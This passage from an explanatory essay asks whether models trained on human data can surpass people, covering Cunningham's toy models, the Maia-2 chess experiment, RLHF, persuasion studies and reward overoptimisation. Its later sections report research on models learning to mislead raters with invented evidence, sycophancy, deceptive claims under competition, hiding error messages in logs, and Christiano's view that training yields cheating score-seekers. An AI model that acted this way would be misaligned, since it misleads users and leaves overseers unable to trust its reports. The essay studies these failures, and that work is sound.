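Someone now asks for (1, −1, −1). Cunningham assumes that people have no reason to expect one weight to be larger than another, so Ana splits her 6 equally between the first and third weights and answers 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Ben splits his 7 equally between the first and second and answers 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. A model that has both people's records can work out all three weights and get the right answer, 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. It could also get there without the weights, by adding the answer only Ana saw to the answer only Ben saw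 and subtracting the one they both saw, which gives 4 + 6 − 8 = 2.

The right answer is higher than both guesses, so neither averaging them nor picking the better one would have produced it. The model therefore meets even the "super-strong" standard on this question.

Its success depends on Ana and Ben recording only what they observed. Suppose each of them instead writes down an answer to every possible question, guessing where necessary. Cunningham conjectures that the model would then learn the average of their beliefs, with these results:

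| Question | Right answer | Ana | Ben | Model trained on observations | Model trained on all their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

The guesses have made the model wrong on two questions that one of the two people could answer exactly. Over the four questions, the model's mean squared error is 4.6, a little worse than Ben's 4.5. Cunningham shows that the model can also be expected to do worse than people on questions outside its training set if they record only some of their observations.

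Language models seem to combine knowledge in this way, but Cunningham had little evidence of it in 2023. He noted that a model could in principle translate between two languages even if no one person speaks both, but said he knew of no explicit confirmation.

Abreu and colleagues tested the idea directly with questions that needed two facts, such as the birthplace of a company's founder. One simulated expert knew who founded the company and another knew where that person was born, but no expert knew both. To teach the model the form of the question, the researchers included in the training data 80,000 two-fact statements that a single expert could have made.

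The model learned nearly all the individual facts but combined them correctly only 34% of the time, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the single facts raised this to 37%. A model can therefore memorise the necessary facts and still fail to combine them. Accuracy rose above 60% when the researchers let the model write out the intermediate step, the founder's name. Each step is then a question that some expert could have answered, so the task becomes one of selection.

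### Different assumptions about the same data

Ana guessed wrongly partly because she assumed her two unknown weights were equal. The assumptions a learner brings to the data are called priors, and they determine how it fills in what it hasn't seen. Cunningham suggests that a model with better priors could find a pattern that people had missed in their own records.

Suppose astronomers record a quantity that rises and falls in a regular cycle, but don't notice the cycle. They might estimate a missing value by copying the nearest recorded one. A model that easily detects cycles could fit the same records better and predict the missing value more accurately.

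You might have to word the prompt carefully to get that prediction. The question "Where will Venus be on 16 June?" calls for the answer an astronomer would give, mistakes included, while completing the sentence "On 16 June Venus was observed to be" calls for a prediction of what the astronomer saw. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people through better priors, but he cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information.

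### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

How the sentence about Venus ends depends on where Venus was, regardless of what the astronomer believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, generalizes from cases like this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He is answering the claim that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to become smarter than the people who wrote it.

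Pretraining uses the same logarithmic penalty as the reward model, applied to the token that came next. The penalty doesn't depend on how well a person could have predicted that token, so the model can keep lowering its penalty even after it predicts better than people do.

Some text is much easier to write than to predict. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them, but a model that has read only as far as the equals sign has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. A scientist who writes a results section has already run the experiment, while the model has to predict how it came out. People also spend hours revising text that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

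Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict which mistake you will make, a model needs to know how you think, and probably the right answer too. He compares the model to an actress who plays you and guesses which errors you would make. Guessing correctly doesn't make her as error-prone as you are.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that resembles this actress. It predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their blunders. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. They then tested whether a simple classifier could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal state. The classifier was about 96% accurate, and its accuracy hardly changed with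 the rating Maia-2 was imitating.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in positions not used for training. Maia-2 evidently still had much of the knowledge it needed to play well while it was imitating weak players. But it had also learned from strong players' games, so the experiment doesn't show that imitating weak players alone would produce the same knowledge.

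Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also makes the stronger claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below the post that the two can be compared only once you say how well each has to be done. Human brains also predict their sensory input, he argued, and doing that perfectly would be as demanding as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the claim that imitation gives a model no reason to exceed human ability. Kulveit accepted that narrower conclusion.

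### A demanding task does not guarantee the ability

Training can reward an ability without producing it. The internet probably contains products of enormous primes followed by their factors, and Yudkowsky says that models obviously won't learn to predict the factors. One commenter argued that there is no reason to think existing designs could ever become good enough at prediction for the argument to matter. The factoring example doesn't settle this, since a model could fail at it and still exceed people at most other things.

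Another commenter raised an objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that predicting the next token well isn't the same as producing a long piece of work. In training, the preceding text is human, but when the model writes, it builds on its own output. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that the model never recovered from, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be free of such errors. The calculation assumes that the model can't correct itself. Someone replied that people also make mistakes as they write, and fix them when they notice.

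If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the hypothetical example of an AI that has to predict each position of Mars in the journal of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe never discovered the laws behind his observations, but training would strengthen whatever in the AI helped it work out how planets move.

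Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar experiment with simulated solar systems. Their model predicted planets' paths accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force acting on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have easily learned to predict the forces, because the same law produces both the forces and the paths. Their model predicted the forces badly, and the formulas that best described its predictions were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems.

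The result supports part of the argument about Brahe. A model can learn to predict where planets will be without being told the law, and that is all it would need to predict the journal. But the model tested here didn't learn the law that would have let it solve a different problem about the same planets.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated symbol, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues entered positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their model learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the forces,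 as in Newton's theory.

Liu and colleagues regard these changes as simple and general, and none of them gave the model the law of gravity. But they chose the last change because they already knew that, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its previous two positions. Researchers looking for an undiscovered law wouldn't know which restriction to try and wouldn't have a correct answer to check the model against.

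## Judging answers that one could not have produced

People need less skill to rate answers than to write demonstrations. You can tell that a joke is funny without being able to write one, and a model that learns from enough of your reactions may come to write jokes that you find funny but could not have written.

### Knowledge that people use but cannot state

Cunningham attributes the difference to tacit knowledge, which people use to make judgments but cannot consciously inspect. *Intuition in the Age of AI*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, credits the idea to Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Cunningham thinks most human knowledge is tacit, and compares it to memory, where people are much better at recognising a word they have seen before than at recalling it.

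His formal version reuses the lists of 1s and −1s from the example of Ana and Ben. Each list now describes something a person could make, such as a slogan, and the weighted sum is the slogan's quality. Each person has tacit weights, which determine how she reacts to a slogan, and explicit weights, which are her own theory of what she likes.

Suppose a copywriter reacts to three features of a slogan. A short slogan gets +3 and a long one −3, a rhyme gets +2 and no rhyme −2, and a price gets −4 and no price +4. Her theory is right about length, but she believes that rhymes are slightly bad (−1) and that prices are good (+2). So she writes a short, unrhymed slogan with a price and expects it to score 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. When she reads it back, she scores it 3 − 2 − 4 = −3. A short, rhyming slogan without a price would have scored 9.

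With three features there are only eight possible slogans, so she could read them all, but with 30 there are more than a billion. If her reactions are consistent and add up in this simple way, 30 well-chosen ratings are enough to work out all 30 weights, and a model can then set each feature to suit her. The resulting slogan is based entirely on her taste, and she likes it at least as much as any of the others.

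Cunningham assumes for simplicity that tacit knowledge is perfect. If the copywriter's reactions are a poor guide to what customers like, the model will find the slogan she likes best, even if customers don't. He also suggests that image generators work by using tacit knowledge of how to recognise pictures to make them. Programs roughly match the average person at recognising pictures but far outperform people at making them.

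### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

A well-known example of this gap in computer science is finding a round trip that visits each of 50 towns on a road map exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle). You can check a proposed trip by looking up 50 roads. You might have to go through about 3 × 10⁶² trips to find one by trying every order, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every map.

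The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

Neural networks can also be better at judging answers than at producing them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to check Hamiltonian cycles accurately without being able to produce them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses this gap to explain why models that wrote new answers during training and learned from a reward model's scores did better than models that learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The result is surprising because a reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons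 used to train it. The paper's hypothesis is that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer and so takes fewer examples.

The comparison with human raters is loose, because a road map can be used to check whether a trip is valid, and nothing similar exists for essays. Even so, some evidence suggests that choosing a good essay is also easier than writing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the better of their own creative writing drafts, and found that they could. The advantage over a single draft grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the bigger of two models. Training on these choices then improved the writing.

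But a model is not always better at judging answers than at producing them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge its own answers. The model's judgment hardly improved, and using it as a reward model brought no gain. The same training improved the judging accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters by 10%.

### How much a rater gains by choosing

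Suppose a model writes several drafts and a rater picks the best. We can work out how good the winner is by assuming that draft quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 16% of drafts are then more than one standard deviation above average, and about 2% are more than two.

A perfect rater choosing among 16 drafts gets, on average, one that is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A real rater's scores follow quality only partly. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely: it is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly with quality, and 0 if they are unrelated to it. When scores and quality are jointly normal, a draft that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in quality. The winning score averages 1.77, so a rater with a correlation of 0.6 gains 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06. In general,

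expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

| Number of drafts | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 | 3.24 |

Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, but each extra draft adds less than the one before. A rater with a correlation of 0.9 gains more from four drafts than one with a correlation of 0.3 gains from 100. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) checked the formula in a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting and found it accurate to about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real raters behave this way.

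Averaging the scores of several raters can raise the correlation. If five raters each have a correlation of 0.6 and make independent errors, their average score has a correlation of about 0.86, and the gain from 16 drafts rises from 1.06 to 1.52.

The formula does not include the rater's own skill at the task. If her usual work is as good as the model's average draft, the draft she picks from 16 will be about one standard deviation better than her usual work. If her work is two standard deviations better than the model's average draft, she would have to read more than 1,000 drafts to find one as good as her own.

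Training can improve answers more than choosing among drafts can, because it shifts the whole distribution towards the winners and the next round starts from there. Three rounds with 16 drafts each would raise quality by about 3.2 standard deviations if the spread of quality and the correlation between the rater's scores and quality stayed the same. Both would probably shrink, because winners tend to resemble one another and a rater who can tell good drafts from bad may not be able to tell excellent ones from good ones.

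The same weakness affects the bottom rows of the table. The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that the rater's scores are as informative about the best drafts as about ordinary ones. If a reward model replaces the rater, choosing from too many drafts can also lead to over-optimisation.

### A backflip and some summaries

Two early experiments showed that the idea worked in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can't demonstrate but can recognise when done well. Their example was a robot with many joints and a non-human body, which a person would struggle to control.

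In their method, a person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good or can't be compared. The rest resembles RLHF for language models, except that the person keeps judging new clips while the robot is training, so the reward model and the robot improve together. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

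The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. DeepMind (2017) reports around 900 responses, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports 900 bits, which is about 113 bytes. That is too little information to describe how to move every joint. The robot learned that by practicing in the simulator, and the raters only had to tell it which movements looked more like a backflip. The researchers didn't know how to write a formula that would reward a backflip.

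For other tasks, the simulator already had a scoring formula, so Christiano and colleagues could compare training on human feedback with training on the true score. On some of these tasks, the systems trained on human feedback did better, perhaps because people also gave credit for partial progress.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the second experiment, in which researchers at OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%, so the smaller model had learned something from the ratings that the larger one had not learned from imitation.

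A larger model trained on ratings won about 70% of its comparisons with the human summaries. Its summaries were longer, and raters tended to like longer ones, but it still won about 65% after a correction for length. The raters were also reasonably careful, agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

These results don't show that the model could summarise better than a person trying to do the same job. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that the human summaries were "TL;DRs" ("too long; didn't read") that people had added to their own posts. Someone who ends a long complaint about a flatmate with a one-line TL;DR may want to be funny or to get people to read the whole thing. Cunningham points out that the raters had explicit criteria, while the writers apparently had no incentive to meet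 them. A peer reviewer, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), called such reference summaries "usually noisy".

Models did less well in a later comparison, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human ones only 35% of the time. The best method, which had learned from written comments on 100 summaries, was preferred 51% of the time, about level with people. Whether a model beats human summaries evidently depends a great deal on who wrote them and why.

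### Persuasion against paid experts

Recent experiments on persuasion make the contest fairer by giving people and models the same goal and audience, and paying the people to win. They are also an especially hard test of learning from people's reactions. Success is measured by the listener's response, so a model can't do well by pleasing a judge while failing at the task, and its human rivals have been persuading one another all their lives. When Cunningham reviewed the evidence in 2023, models wrote about as persuasively as the average person, and none of the studies he found showed a clear lead.

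*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell listeners which kind they had. They compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

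The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The survey workers in the second row of the table had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers took part in a later experiment with the same format.

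| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best survey workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. The AI therefore met Cunningham's "strong" grade on this task against everyone in the first two experiments.

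The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by about 21p per listener and the canvassers by about 7p.

When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The lead on donations had disappeared. The contest was by text, between strangers, with people who had signed up for paid surveys, so it is weak evidence about a salesperson you meet in person or a friend whose advice you trust.

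### What training on people's responses contributed

The evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The study also doesn't prove that learning from human reactions produces superhuman persuaders, because the researchers used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with written instructions, and describe no training for persuasion.

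Limiting the AI to human typing speed cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. The AI is a very good persuader, since it still matched champion debaters at human typing speed, but its advantage over them came mostly from being faster.

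*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the better evidence on the effect of training itself. Its experiments involved 76,977 people. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. Before each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This is the selection procedure from the table of drafts, but it uses listeners' actual changes of mind instead of a rater's opinion.

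Using the judge to select replies added 2.3 points on open models, whose developers publish the parameters. One model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Training the open models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Learning to judge replies therefore helped more than learning to imitate good ones, although the judge also had about six times as much data.

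Selection added just 0.6 points on commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose from. That fits the formula, in which the gain is a multiple of the spread between drafts. They also think their method understates what selection could do, because it chose only among replies to the same instructions.

The lead over elite debaters in the 2026 experiments was 4.6 points, so 0.6 points is a small fraction of it, even allowing for the differences between the two sets of experiments. Human responses also helped the researchers choose a prompt. In 2025 they tested eight instructions on listeners, and the best one, to argue with facts and evidence, beat a plain request to be persuasive by 2.3 points. The 2026 models received that instruction for the policy debates.

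The developers' own training may matter more than either. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, while a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. OpenAI's training presumably included human ratings, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the 3.5-point difference came from them.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a model directly on real listeners' changes of mind. Two papers tried it with other language models as the listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), small models became more persuasive, even to listeners they had not trained with, but remained less persuasive than the leading models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the average shift in a stubborn listener's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86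 for one model. The models also made up more claims, rising from about one per conversation to more than six. Training rewards whatever moves the listener, which can include false claims.

### When judging is as hard as doing

The case for ratings depends on raters being able to tell better from worse among the answers the model can produce, which has little to do with how well they could do the task themselves. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* puts the limit at "the discrimination ability of its judge". That limit is far above what the judge could produce for some tasks, such as the backflip, but may be no higher for others.

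Long-range plans are an obvious example of answers that are hard to judge. Suppose a rater has to choose between two thirty-year plans for a country's electricity supply. To know which is better, she has to forecast demand, fuel prices and new technology, and work out how each plan would perform, which is most of the work of drawing up a plan. If she doesn't do that work, she will probably go by how thorough and confident each plan sounds.

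Suppose her scores then have a correlation of only 0.1 with how the plans would turn out. Choosing the plan she scores highest out of 1,000 would improve the outcome by 0.32 standard deviations on average, slightly less than a rater with a correlation of 0.6 gains by choosing between two. Her scores might be more accurate if she had help, such as another model checking the forecasts one by one. But when she has to choose, nearly everything that will make a plan good or bad has yet to happen, whereas a rater judging a backflip can see most of it in a two-second clip.

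## What happens when raters reward the wrong answers

If the rater choosing between two electricity plans is in effect guessing, her ratings push the model in no particular direction and it stops improving. If she reliably prefers plans with longer appendices, the model learns to write longer appendices, and her ratings go up, which looks like progress to the developer.

The error floor discussed earlier only limits how good a model can get, but further training sometimes makes the model worse. One cause is a reward model that wrongly predicts what raters would prefer, which a developer can discover by showing the new answers to the raters. If the raters themselves are mistaken, asking them again won't reveal the problem.

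### Over-optimising a predicted rating

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a flawed reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and recorded how the larger model's score changed.

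They did this both by reinforcement learning and by having the reward model pick the best of n drafts, which they call best-of-n selection. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward R then followed

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model's average reward is 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the true score. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

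With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n selection, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The divergence for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of drafts, n.

| d | Number of drafts (approximate) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 drafts gives an answer no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives one no better than a random draft. The reward model's score rises throughout the table. With reinforcement learning, answer quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but it fitted the rest of the curve well.

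The earlier formula for choosing among drafts has no such peak, so more drafts always help. Gao and colleagues show that the same holds whenever quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed. They therefore attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

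Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty was less useful than its purpose in InstructGPT would suggest. It had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the peak true score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. This assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, which nobody had checked.

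Some later methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If σ is the spread of quality among answers, K the divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given request, then

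gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1, the most favourable case, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. So 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by 37%. The formula also indicates that a developer can safely let the model drift about as far as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, peak quality grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M. The logarithm itself fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested random mistakes in the labels, but not mistakes that most raters share, and they have not yet tried human ratings.

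### Raters who approve wrong answers

In these experiments, the stand-in rater was right by definition, so no answer could fool it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people, who can be fooled, on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

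The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For reading, they used two reward models. One was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated similar arguments with no time limit, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. Raters agreed with this reward almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

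| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, raters without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the raters would have done better after training by tossing a coin.

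Raters put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But those programs were harder to check because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Raters therefore relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, yet only the original model's program failed the rater's tests. When defending wrong answers in the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often.

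Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models got better at producing what the reward measured, and this carried over to real people whose tests they had never seen. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the raters worked under time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems or more careful experts. The limits on the raters seem realistic for paid rating work, though, given the contractor's account of losing pay on tasks that ran over time.

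### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. A user who has called a business plan brilliant may rate an answer higher if it agrees. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or long.

Training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong tendency. Suppose raters choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering answer then scores 0.41 higher. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). If β is 0.1, as in the earlier illustration, and the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the flattering answer 98% of the time.

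In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off, but the company released it anyway.

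A Stanford experiment found that training language models to win approval can also make them less truthful. According to IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip*, Batu El and colleagues had pairs of models compete to win over an audience simulated by GPT-4o mini, then trained them on the winning texts. In the sales task, success rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

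The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, so the instruction did not outweigh the reward. However, a simulated audience may be easier to mislead than a real one.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' raters could inspect the whole program but had little time. But when a model runs commands or reads web pages, the rater may see only a log or the final answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF teaches in that situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened and rates the outcome she expects given that belief.

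One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. In an illustration with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error, and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

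| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors. The rater would rate showing errors higher than hiding them only if she believed that a log with no errors meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

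Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the assistant earns a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. If a rater instead suspects that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, training can favour long, detailed logs that she would rather not read. The researchers call this "overjustification", and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

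They also prove that training can fail in only these two ways in their setting. Suppose training settles on a behaviour that looks better to the rater than the best behaviour but is actually worse. The gap between apparent and true value must then be larger for the behaviour that training chose. So the rater must overestimate that behaviour more than the best one, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

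A developer who knew what raters believed could interpret their ratings better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes gave the hand credit because they thought it was holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the rating as praise for grasping the ball, since that is what the rater thought she saw.

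Lang and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on four toy problems, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. It found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. The correction failed on the fourth problem because the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how differently the user values the two cases.

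Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify. Lang and Forré suggest that a developer might not need to model these beliefs exactly, and could approximate them using the internal representations of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### Christiano's view that training produces score-seekers

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks these failures come from a deeper problem. In October 2026 he told reporters that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. In three lectures in Toronto that November, speaking only for himself, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people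 to get them.

MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Developers keep the models that earn the highest scores, and cheating sometimes earns a higher score than honest work. Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, so penalties can teach the model to cheat more carefully. MeteoWeb presents this effect without qualification, while the introduction to the published lectures claims only that models "sometimes" learn to cheat more cleverly.

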